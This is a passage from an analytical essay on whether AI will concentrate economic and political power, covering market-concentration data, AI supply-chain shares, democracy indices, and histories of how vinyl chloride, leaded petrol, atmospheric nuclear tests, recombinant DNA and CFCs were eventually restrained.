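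*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) finds concentration within and across several layers of the AI industry. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition among developers, but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market later.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject the comparison with railways. They argue that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. If $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs can bring in more than $10 billion, there is room for several firms. Followers also pay far less for training than leaders do. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and in late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better one for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib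 cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost $12.5 million two years later.

They also doubt that the feedback loop is strong. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so well-designed problems help more than records of customers' chats. Customers who prefer one model for mathematics and another for code may also keep paying for both.

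The DeepSeek figure leaves out the cost of the research that made such a cheap model possible, although a company that copied the published method could skip much of that work. A bigger difficulty is that building a leading model is becoming more expensive, even though catching up is getting cheaper. *Trends in AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the cost of training leading models is rising 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for three years, the cost of a $1 billion training run would rise to about $43 billion. Few companies could afford this unless their revenue grew at a similar pace.

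Prices for users are falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI earlier found annual falls of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the test and the score to be matched. For instance, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, so they may not last.

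Cheap AI spreads its benefits widely, but it spreads power only where a good model is enough. When two armies fight, or hackers attack a defended network, each side needs a better model than its opponent has. Last year's model gives neither side an advantage because everybody can buy it.

Goldstein and Salib themselves distinguish market power from power in general. In one of their scenarios, set in 2045, four AI companies have automated about 6 per cent of a $672 trillion world economy, and each has annual revenue of $10 trillion. Competition holds their profit margins to 1 per cent, so each makes a profit of $100 billion, about as much as the most successful technology companies make now. The companies have no monopoly power but are still "immensely powerful". That seems right, since a company with thin profits can still decide whom to serve, what its systems will refuse to do and how far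 to cooperate with a government.

The sceptics' political argument is that extreme concentration would leave nearly everyone worse off, including most generals, officials, investors and foreign governments. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed military, intelligence and civilian leaders who could turn against them, and that chief executives need boards and senior staff. European states repeatedly allied against Napoleon and eventually defeated him.

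But people with a common interest don't always act together. In ancient China, Qin's rivals formed alliances against it, but the alliances kept falling apart and Qin defeated the rivals one after another. An ambitious leader can make separate deals with members of an opposing alliance or move in steps too small to provoke a fight. Stead and Hobbs also fear that loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's orders without the coalition of people that leaders need today. The sceptics' argument is therefore more reassuring about the present than about a heavily automated future.

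### A century of American companies

The longest detailed record of company size comes from American tax returns. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tables that the Internal Revenue Service has published since 1918. The tables group corporations into size bands and give the number of firms in each band and their total assets, sales or income, but they don't identify individual companies. The researchers estimated the shares of the largest firms by fitting a statistical curve to each band.

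Between the early 1930s and 2018, the largest 1 per cent of corporations increased their share of all corporate assets from 70 to 97 per cent, and the share held by the largest 0.1 per cent rose from 47 to 88 per cent. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the top 1 per cent by sales now take 80 per cent of revenue, up from 60 per cent in 1969.

Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. This order fits the spread of mass production, followed by that of information technology. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers found that economies of scale explain the long trend better than globalisation or changes in regulation do, though weaker antitrust enforcement may explain what happened in particular markets.

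The United States has roughly six million corporations, so the top 0.1 per cent, despite its very large share of assets, is about 6,000 companies, many of them rivals. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the very largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. They also make no claim about market power. Profits as a share of sales show no lasting rise over the century. They fell gradually from the 1940s to the 1980s and have risen slightly since.

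Economists disagree more about markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more of it. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the average American markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2019) cites a contrary finding that markups have been fairly flat since the mid-1980s once costs include marketing and management. The tax data therefore show that production has moved into larger firms, but not that those firms can charge what they like.

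### Ten towns and one chain

Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25<sup>2</sup>, or 2,500. Squaring gives extra weight to big firms, so a market with one firm at 50 per cent and fifty at 1 per cent scores 2,550, slightly more than four equal firms. Since 2023, American antitrust agencies have considered a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Their previous threshold was 2,500.

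The score depends on the market's boundaries. If ten equal towns each have one independent shop, every town has a monopoly, but each shop has only 10 per cent of national sales. If a chain then opens in every town and takes half the trade in each, every town has two equal competitors. Nationally, the chain's 50 per cent share contributes 2,500 to the index, and the ten independents, with 5 per cent each, together contribute 250.

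| Situation | Index in each town | National index |
|---|---|---|
| One independent shop per town | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A chain takes half of every town | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| The chain drives out the independents | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Much of the American economy seems to have moved from the first row towards the second. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues used a private database of American business sites and their owners from 1990 to 2014. Concentration rose nationally in most industries, but average concentration within cities, counties and ZIP codes fell, and it fell fastest in the smallest areas. Industries where local concentration fell accounted for 78 per cent of the study's employment and 72 per cent of its sales.

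Large firms contributed to both trends. When Walmart opens a store, the index for that kind of shop in the ZIP code drops by about 1,500 points. Some existing shops close, but the number of competitors rises by about three for every four new Walmarts and stays higher for at least seven years. In a minority of industries, though, the leading firms' expansion raised local concentration, as in the table's third row.

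Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, defined markets by what shoppers would accept as substitutes. Official statistics instead put drinks cans and paint cans in one industry and plastic drinks bottles in another. Benkard and colleagues used a survey that asks about 25,000 Americans a year which brands they buy, and traced the brands to their owners. Between 1994 and 2019, the proportion of product markets scoring above 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration fell from 44.4 to 36.6 per cent.

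Concentration rose only when they combined related products into broad sectors. They attribute this to efficient firms expanding into one another's markets. Unilever, Procter & Gamble and Johnson & Johnson now compete across a wide range of health and cleaning products, so each is bigger overall but faces more rivals for any one product. Concentration was still high, however, with a median score over the whole period of 2,180. That is above the present threshold, whereas averages from census data had looked harmless. These figures therefore support the sceptics on the direction of change more than on how competitive American markets are.

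The evidence has gaps. Benkard and colleagues acknowledge another study that found retail concentration rising both locally and nationally. Their survey records whether people bought a brand but not how much, and largely leaves out goods that businesses sell to each other. In ProMarket, Rossi-Hansberg and his co-authors defend their database by noting that its county employment figures closely match official ones. All these studies cover the United States, and other countries may differ.

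Local shares probably matter more for prices, because a shopper gains nothing from a rival shop 500 miles away, but national size may matter more for politics, because a national law applies in every town. Suppose the shops in the ten towns sell $1 billion of goods a year, a change in the law would be worth 1 per cent of sales, and campaigning for it would cost $2 million. The chain would gain $5 million, so it would pay for the campaign. An independent shop would gain only $500,000 and would have to persuade others to share the cost. Before the chain arrived, no shop would have gained enough to campaign alone.

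Small businesses can overcome this by forming associations, some of which are very influential. But Rossi-Hansberg and his co-authors concede that firms can exploit their national size by squeezing suppliers or "capturing political institutions". A town may therefore gain shops while its residents lose some of their say over the rules those shops must follow.

### Who controls the inputs to AI

Some layers of AI are much more concentrated than others. The table combines figures from Akimitsu and from Stead and Hobbs. The sources do not all give a full set of market shares, so the index for AI chips is a minimum that counts only Nvidia's share.

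| Layer | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models, one platform, July 2026 | 19%, one provider | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | 63%, three companies | 1,410 |
| Chip design software, 2025 | 74%, three companies | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2025 | About 57%, one company | 4,174 |
| AI chips by sales value, early 2026 | 83%, Nvidia | At least 6,900 |
| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 |
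| Primary gallium, 2025 | 99%, China | 9,804 |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Stead and Hobbs. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share at 92 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2021 source. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share may have fallen even if TSMC's hasn't.

Nvidia's lead looks easier to challenge. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Google's own AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. But TSMC makes the main processors for both companies, so more competition in chip design doesn't remove the bottleneck in manufacturing.

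Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rented abroad. Stead and Hobbs say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone control over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, in which Meta owned about 10 per cent, leaving at most 61 per cent for those three and Oracle combined. Epoch AI publishes its data and methods, so its figures deserve more weight.

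A combined 71 per cent share for five companies might not concern an antitrust agency. If Google has 25 per cent and the other four split the remaining 46 equally, the five add only about 1,150 to the index. Agencies use the index to judge whether a merger threatens competition, and it was never meant to measure whether five companies could together decide who gets to train an advanced AI model.

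The companies that use chips also do not always own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent.

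Their share could grow quickly. If the two companies had 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and over 80 per cent after five. This would require extraordinary investment, since world spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Rivals also depend on one another. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay its competitor xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity.

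The minerals at the start of the supply chain are the clearest case of state control. Gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, but manufacturers can't make some chips without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. In November 2025, it suspended the ban for a year.

This concentration comes more from industrial policy than from geology. China mines 78 per cent of the world's graphite but processes 93 per cent, and it refines most of the world's cobalt although the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of it. Other countries could build refineries, which supports the sceptics' belief that rivals eventually appear. But refineries take years to build, so new ones could not quickly replace supplies cut off by an export ban, which takes effect at once.

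*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that the danger to people's rights is greatest when they need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective appeal. This is a better test of power than market share alone. A hospital that has built its systems around one cloud company's software could face all four conditions even if that company has only a fifth of the market.

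### Open and closed models

The low index for model use comes from OpenRouter, a platform where software developers choose among models from many companies. Its customers are the people most likely to compare providers. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, most of whom have no reason to use OpenRouter, so AI use as a whole is probably more concentrated than the index suggests.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers' models for 33 per cent. Chinese companies reached this share with only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, in part because other companies can run open-weight models on their own chips. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has less control than the owner of a closed model with the same share, who can raise the price, refuse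 a customer or withdraw the model.

The gap in ability between open-weight models and the leading models is fairly small. Goldstein and Salib say that open-weight models match the leading model of about six months earlier. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leaders by a year or less. This small gap limits how much the leading companies can charge and what they can forbid.

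Open models limit a company's power less when it keeps its best model for internal use, since outsiders then underestimate its lead. Serving millions of people still takes many chips, even when the model is free. A company that publishes one model can also decide not to publish the next. Open models also make Bostrom's problem worse, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after people have copied it.

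Development of leading models is much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu calculates that the index was only about 490 in 2025 when measured by organisation. When measured by the developers' home countries, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the last figure is based on just 23 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models counted in 2025, and American ones released 68. A customer in Kenya or France can therefore choose among many companies, but nearly all of them are subject to either the Chinese or the American government.

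### Measuring the power of governments

The most widely used data on political concentration come from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. It asks several experts on each country whether, for example, parliament investigates ministers and the government obeys the courts. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who score more harshly than others. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025* counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. It found 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. Freedom House, an American organisation with its own scoring system, recorded declines in political rights and civil liberties in 60 countries in 2024 and improvements in 34.

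Democratic decline differs somewhat from a stronger executive, since a president can win a fair election and then ignore the courts. V-Dem's separate indices of legislative and judicial constraints on the executive are more relevant here. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a low score means that the executive faces little effective opposition from that branch. These indices still measure only a government's freedom from domestic restraint, not its overall strength. The ruler of a very poor state may face no opposition at home and still have little influence over any technology.

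The main dispute over method is about how far to trust expert judgments. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the previous decade, and suggested that constant news about democratic crisis might have made experts more pessimistic. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they found no sign of this bias, and that simple counts miss subtler methods, such as pressure on judges or the press. A count of election defeats would not show that a ruling party had lost some support but still won because it controls television, but readers can't easily check an expert's impression either.

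The size of the decline in democracy also depends on how researchers weight countries. V-Dem reports that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. India has about 18 per cent of the world's population, and V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since the late 2010s, a judgement the Indian government rejects. If India counted as a democracy, the figure would be about 54 per cent. A small change in one country's score can therefore move the world figure by about 18 percentage points. An average that gives every country equal weight shows a milder decline.

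Resistance often succeeds, at least for a while. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, found that about half of all episodes of democratic decline since 1900 ended in a reversal, as did nearly three-quarters of those in the past thirty years. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics' belief that people push back. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, replies that most of the recent recoveries did not last.

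Bright Line Watch, which surveys several hundred political scientists, reported that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 to 55 out of 100 between November 2024 and February 2025. Most American political scientists lean left, so dislike of the new president, Donald Trump, may explain part of the drop. Counting official acts avoids that problem but doesn't measure their effects. Trump signed about 225 executive orders in 2025, compared with 220 in the whole of his first term. But an order renaming the Gulf of Mexico counts the same as one that reorganises a government department, and a court may block an order entirely.

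For dangerous technologies, the world average matters less than the constraints on the few governments that control them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and V-Dem classed five of them as autocracies at the end of 2024: China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia. The other four were democracies, but a democratic constitution doesn't always limit a leader's power to use these weapons. The American president, for example, has sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

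## Whether counterweights have restrained dangerous technologies before

Market shares and ratings of governments show who can steer a technology, but we need history to learn whether anyone else has made them change direction. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue that a society can develop technology in many directions, and that those in charge usually pick the one that suits them. They argue that most people benefit only when organised groups can contest the choice.

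### The evidence of the weavers

In medieval Europe, lords and churchmen took the extra output that better farming produced, according to a review of the book in Publishers Weekly. *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes the central case, the British cotton industry, in detail. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn helped people who wove cloth at home, and many former spinners took up the handloom.

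Then factories adopted the power loom. In 1806, handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week, twice as much as cotton factory workers. By 1820, they earned over a quarter less than factory workers, whose pay had hardly changed. Average pay across the industry fell from 200 pence to 108, while output per worker rose quickly.

Acemoglu and Johnson explain this partly by economics. Wages depend on how much one more worker would add to output, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home, so factories had little use for the weavers' skill. Their other explanation is political. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law stopped workers from bargaining collectively. Factory owners agreed not to hire anyone who had left another local employer. After about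 1850, railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work, more people gained the vote, and unions became stronger.

Because jobs and rights both improved, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Wages across the economy began to rise steadily in the mid- to late 1830s, decades before most working men could vote, so new jobs probably explain much of the early improvement.

Historians also disagree about the wage figures. Average real wages rose by 8 to 40 per cent between 1770 and 1833, depending on the data. The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda read the figures more optimistically than Acemoglu and Johnson do. But even a 40 per cent rise is only about half a per cent a year, and nobody disputes that the weavers' pay collapsed.

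In a hostile review of the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, an economic historian points out that people today, including the descendants of workers who lost out at first, are about thirty times richer than people were two centuries ago, and asks how officials would know which technologies to favour. The first point is true but doesn't help someone who loses a livelihood at forty. The second is a serious difficulty, because a government able to redirect technology could redirect it badly. CEPR, a left-leaning American think tank, makes the opposite complaint, that the book should have gone further in arguing that the well-off also rely on political power to secure their gains.

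In a more favourable review of *Power and Progress*, the economist Caprettini (2023) makes a criticism more relevant here, that the book mostly studies technologies societies adopted and gives little attention to those they rejected. To show that powerful people chose a direction, a historian must find a workable alternative that they turned down. Caprettini adds that the theory can't explain why some ideas without powerful supporters eventually win.

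The weavers also had a direct reason to fight, since they were losing their income. People whom a technology might poison or kill often don't know they are at risk, so their case needs separate evidence.

### Five dangerous technologies

The table compares five technologies that people eventually restrained. Each period starts when a qualified person first had specific grounds for alarm and ends when rules began to cut the danger substantially.

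| Technology | Who held power | Who opposed them | From warning to restraint | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride in American factories | Chemical companies | A company doctor, independent scientists, unions, a new regulator | 1959 to 1975 | News of four deaths from a rare cancer |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | Oil, car and chemical companies | Public health scientists, later Congress and regulators | 1922 to the mid-1970s | Independent research, and new car parts that lead ruined |
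| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | The American, Soviet and British governments | Scientists, parents, non-nuclear states | 1954 to 1963 | Bargaining between the superpowers, under public pressure |
| Recombinant DNA in the United States | Biologists and their main funder | Other biologists, a city council | 1974 to 1976 | A voluntary pause, then conditions on grants |
| Chemicals that destroy ozone | A few chemical companies | Scientists, consumers, several governments | 1974 to 1989 | The ozone hole, substitutes and a treaty |

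The length of these waits depends on the starting point. For leaded petrol, the wait was about half a century from the first warnings, but only a decade from the first research that overturned the industry's account. Much of the difference between long and short waits depended on who controlled the evidence.

### Companies that controlled the evidence

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In 1954, the American chemical industry's trade association set a workplace limit of 500 parts per million for the gas. *Vinyl chloride*, by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues, uses internal documents to trace what companies knew. In 1959, a toxicologist at Dow Chemical privately warned that this limit would cause "appreciable injury" to full-time workers. By 1961, company toxicologists were recommending a limit of 50 parts per million. In 1964, John Creech, a doctor working for the manufacturer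 B. F. Goodrich, found workers with a painful disease that destroyed the bones of their fingers. Goodrich's medical director told the doctor at another plant to look for cases "as quietly as possible".

In 1972, American and European companies agreed to keep new Italian experiments on vinyl chloride secret. The gas had caused cancer in animals at 250 parts per million, half the legal limit in American factories. When the companies met government scientists the following July, they didn't mention this result.

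The secrecy ended in January 1974, when Goodrich announced that workers at one plant had died of a rare liver cancer that killed about two dozen Americans a year. Creech had found four such deaths among several hundred workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal regulator only three years old, cut the limit to 50 parts per million in April 1974 and to 1 part per million a year later. Public evidence thus led to a strict limit within fifteen months, after fifteen years in which private evidence had achieved almost nothing. The industry had forecast costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of 2 million jobs. Compliance cost $278 million, about 0.3 per cent of the highest forecast.

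Unions helped make the American limit strict. The Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers Union, which had already gone on strike over safety, demanded that employers reduce exposure to an undetectable level. In Britain, where the main unions were less active on the issue, a committee of unions, employers and government settled on a weaker code that recommended 25 parts per million. Britain also had different laws and regulators, so the unions may not explain the whole difference.

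Luck mattered too. Charlie Clutterbuck, a scientist who worked with British unions at the time, thinks the cause was impossible to deny because the cancer was so rare. If the gas had caused lung cancer instead, people might still be arguing about it. Britain also had only about a dozen plants making the gas or the plastic, which made the danger affordable to control. A related solvent, trichloroethylene, was in every engineering workshop and would have been much harder to control.

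Leaded petrol took far longer to restrain. The European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards* recounts that a chemist warned the US Public Health Service about it in 1922. Two years later, workers making the lead additive began to hallucinate and die. In May 1925 the government held a conference that lasted less than seven hours, then appointed an expert committee. The committee spent seven months studying 252 people and found no good grounds for a ban, but it urged the government to fund long-term research. The government never did, and for the next forty years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all the studies.

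Their leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, the authority behind the mistaken limit on safe exposure. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, who were also breathing the fumes. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was a natural and harmless part of the body. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had worked out the age of the Earth, showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry. Kehoe also investigated the bone disease for Goodrich, so two industries relied on the same expert.

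Commercial interests and regulation, as well as better evidence, helped end leaded petrol. As the Oxford Lead Symposium explains, lead ruined the platinum in catalytic converters, which carmakers were adopting to reduce exhaust fumes. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now had a commercial reason to want unleaded petrol. After Japan had acted, American regulators also limited lead on health grounds, in case someone invented a converter that lead didn't damage. The industry fought them in court and lost.

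This history also includes what Caprettini found lacking, a workable alternative that powerful people turned down. In 1921, General Motors' chemist Thomas Midgley drove a car from Ohio to Indiana on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol, and praised the mixture for preventing engine knock, the problem that lead later solved. By 1925, with money invested in lead, Midgley and his boss denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol was more expensive, so it might have lost anyway. But the public never got a proper comparison, and in 1936 a federal regulator ordered a competitor to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous.

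### Fallout and gene splicing

Governments can control evidence just as companies do. The US Atomic Energy Commission ran nuclear tests and also reassured the public about them. After the Castle Bravo accident of 1954, outsiders began to gather their own evidence about fallout. Scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth and measured their strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body absorbs much as it does calcium. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by thousands of scientists, and in 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated.

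The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the others followed. The three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. They couldn't agree to ban underground tests, because the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for cheating and the Soviet Union offered three. A ban on atmospheric tests needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect those tests from far away.

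Public pressure gave Western leaders a reason to negotiate and helped the Partial Test Ban Treaty through the US Senate by 80 votes to 19. It explains much less about why the Soviet government agreed, since that government did not permit independent protest. Bargaining and how easily tests could be detected determined what the treaty covered. The campaign against testing ended most of the fallout but had little effect on the arms race, since the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also did not change the secrecy about the weapons or who had the authority to launch them.

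Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the only one of the five where restraint came before any known injury. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Biologists largely complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

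Self-restraint was relatively easy for recombinant DNA researchers. Few laboratories could do the work, the pause was short, and a scientist who ignored the rules could lose a grant. The organisers of the Asilomar conference also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference had no bearing on the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme.

Local politicians thought the scientists shouldn't decide alone. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for such experiments, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier ones for several months. It appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor. After hearing experts on both sides, the residents allowed the research to go ahead under stricter conditions than the federal ones. This is a real example of the kind of citizens' jury Kemp recommends, and a better guide than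 an imagined jury on the atomic bomb. The residents could understand the subject and improve the rules, but they didn't block the research.

The experiments turned out to be safer than many had feared, and the NIH began to relax its rules in 1978. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, so the precautions evidently did little lasting damage. They were also easy to undo once people knew more, which is what Collingridge wanted from decisions about technology.

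### Why the ozone treaty is a hard case

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Other uses kept growing. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989. The protocol first required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996.

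The most successful environmental treaty, the Montreal Protocol, dealt with a concentrated industry, and anyone who blames concentrated power for dangerous technologies has to explain why. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Governments had only a few producers to deal with, as with ASML's chipmaking machines. Large chemical companies could also afford to develop substitutes, and a ban on cheap CFCs would give them a market for these more expensive products. Thousands of small producers would have lacked both the laboratories and the incentive to develop substitutes.

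Later events support this explanation. Atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC rose again after 2012. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found small foam factories using the gas illegally. These small, scattered users had hidden violations that a company like DuPont could not have hidden.

Yet DuPont also used its position to delay. In 1975, it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It cut back its work on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In early March 1988, six months after governments had signed the protocol, its chief executive told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported worldwide ozone losses, DuPont announced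 that it would stop making CFCs.

Leaded petrol is a useful comparison with CFCs because its additive came from an equally concentrated industry. DuPont was involved in both, and Thomas Midgley developed both products. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained Ethyl's additive, and this dominance helped to prolong the danger. Two differences seem important. Public bodies paid for much of the research on ozone, so no company could decide what scientists studied. DuPont could also expect to profit from replacements for CFCs, while Ethyl depended on a single product.

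The Montreal Protocol is therefore evidence that concentration does not always make a technology harder to control. Having few producers makes enforcement easier when governments already have good evidence and the power to act. But it can also make that evidence harder to obtain, as the secrecy agreement on vinyl chloride shows. DuPont also never had power over the governments that regulated it, which makes the CFC industry very different from a company or state that nobody can overrule. Those governments required treaty members to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 they paid poorer countries to switch.

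### When public pressure blocks something useful

People who can stop a dangerous technology can also stop a beneficial one. In the European Environment Agency's study, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of responding to false alarms. They confirmed only four as false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a crop disease called Southern leaf corn blight, and the 1976 American vaccination campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About a third of the alleged false alarms concerned real dangers, and the evidence on another third was unsettled. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

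That conclusion is too strong. A case counted as a mistake only if there was at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected danger was absent. Restricting a technology with a small but real danger would therefore not count, even if people used something worse instead. The 88 cases were also a list of alleged mistakes, not a sample of regulations, so four in 88 doesn't show how often regulators overreact.

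Food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects, is a fairly clear example of public pressure doing harm. International reviews have repeatedly found irradiated food safe, but consumers' reluctance has kept it rare. Estimates by the US Department of Agriculture suggested that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs.

Nuclear power is a much more important and more disputed case. Its supporters point out that, by standard estimates, coal causes hundreds of times more deaths per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even including deaths from the Chernobyl disaster. Most of the coal deaths come from air pollution. Protesters who blocked a reactor may therefore have caused more deaths than they prevented, as well as more global warming.

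Hansen and Tickner reject nuclear power as an example of a false alarm. They argue that accidents and radioactive waste are real dangers, and that American companies stopped ordering reactors mainly because of cost. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, electricity companies had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity made expensive plants unattractive. This is good evidence that protesters did not cause the whole American decline, though protests and lawsuits also caused delays that raised costs.

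In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent against opening their first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf. The station was already built, so cost can't explain why it never opened. Austria later built a coal-fired station nearby. Germany closed working reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the fossil fuels that replaced them caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

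Public pressure has almost certainly blocked a safer technology, nuclear power, in some places. Some opponents had reasons besides accidents, such as the fear that civilian reactors would help more countries build nuclear weapons, and deaths from air pollution don't settle that argument. Still, people mobilise more readily against a dramatic danger than against a familiar one that kills more people, such as coal smoke. An effective counterweight needs good information about the alternatives as well as the power to block a technology.

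### What a fair sample would look like

The five histories prove that restraint is possible, even against rich companies and nuclear-armed states. They also suggest how it happens, because similar obstacles and remedies recur in different industries. They can't show how often counterweights succeed, because the list includes only technologies that someone eventually restrained.

Successes alone can't show that campaigns cause restraint. Suppose campaigners oppose 40 out of 100 dangerous technologies and governments restrain 20 of them, while governments also restrain 30 of the 60 that nobody campaigns against. Governments restrain half of each group, so the campaigns have made no difference, but a historian who studied only the 20 successes could still conclude that campaigns work.

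Collections of failures have the opposite problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes, which together contain 34 case-study chapters, according to the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013). Every case in the first volume was an ignored warning. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable.

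A fairer study would start with every serious warning scientists published in a given period, before anyone knew how it would turn out. It would include dangers that nobody restrained, such as most fossil fuel use, and fears that proved baseless. Researchers would rate the strength of each side without knowing the outcome. They would keep unresolved cases in the data and record how long each had lasted, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive. The sample would also need more countries, particularly dictatorships, because three of the five histories here are mainly American.

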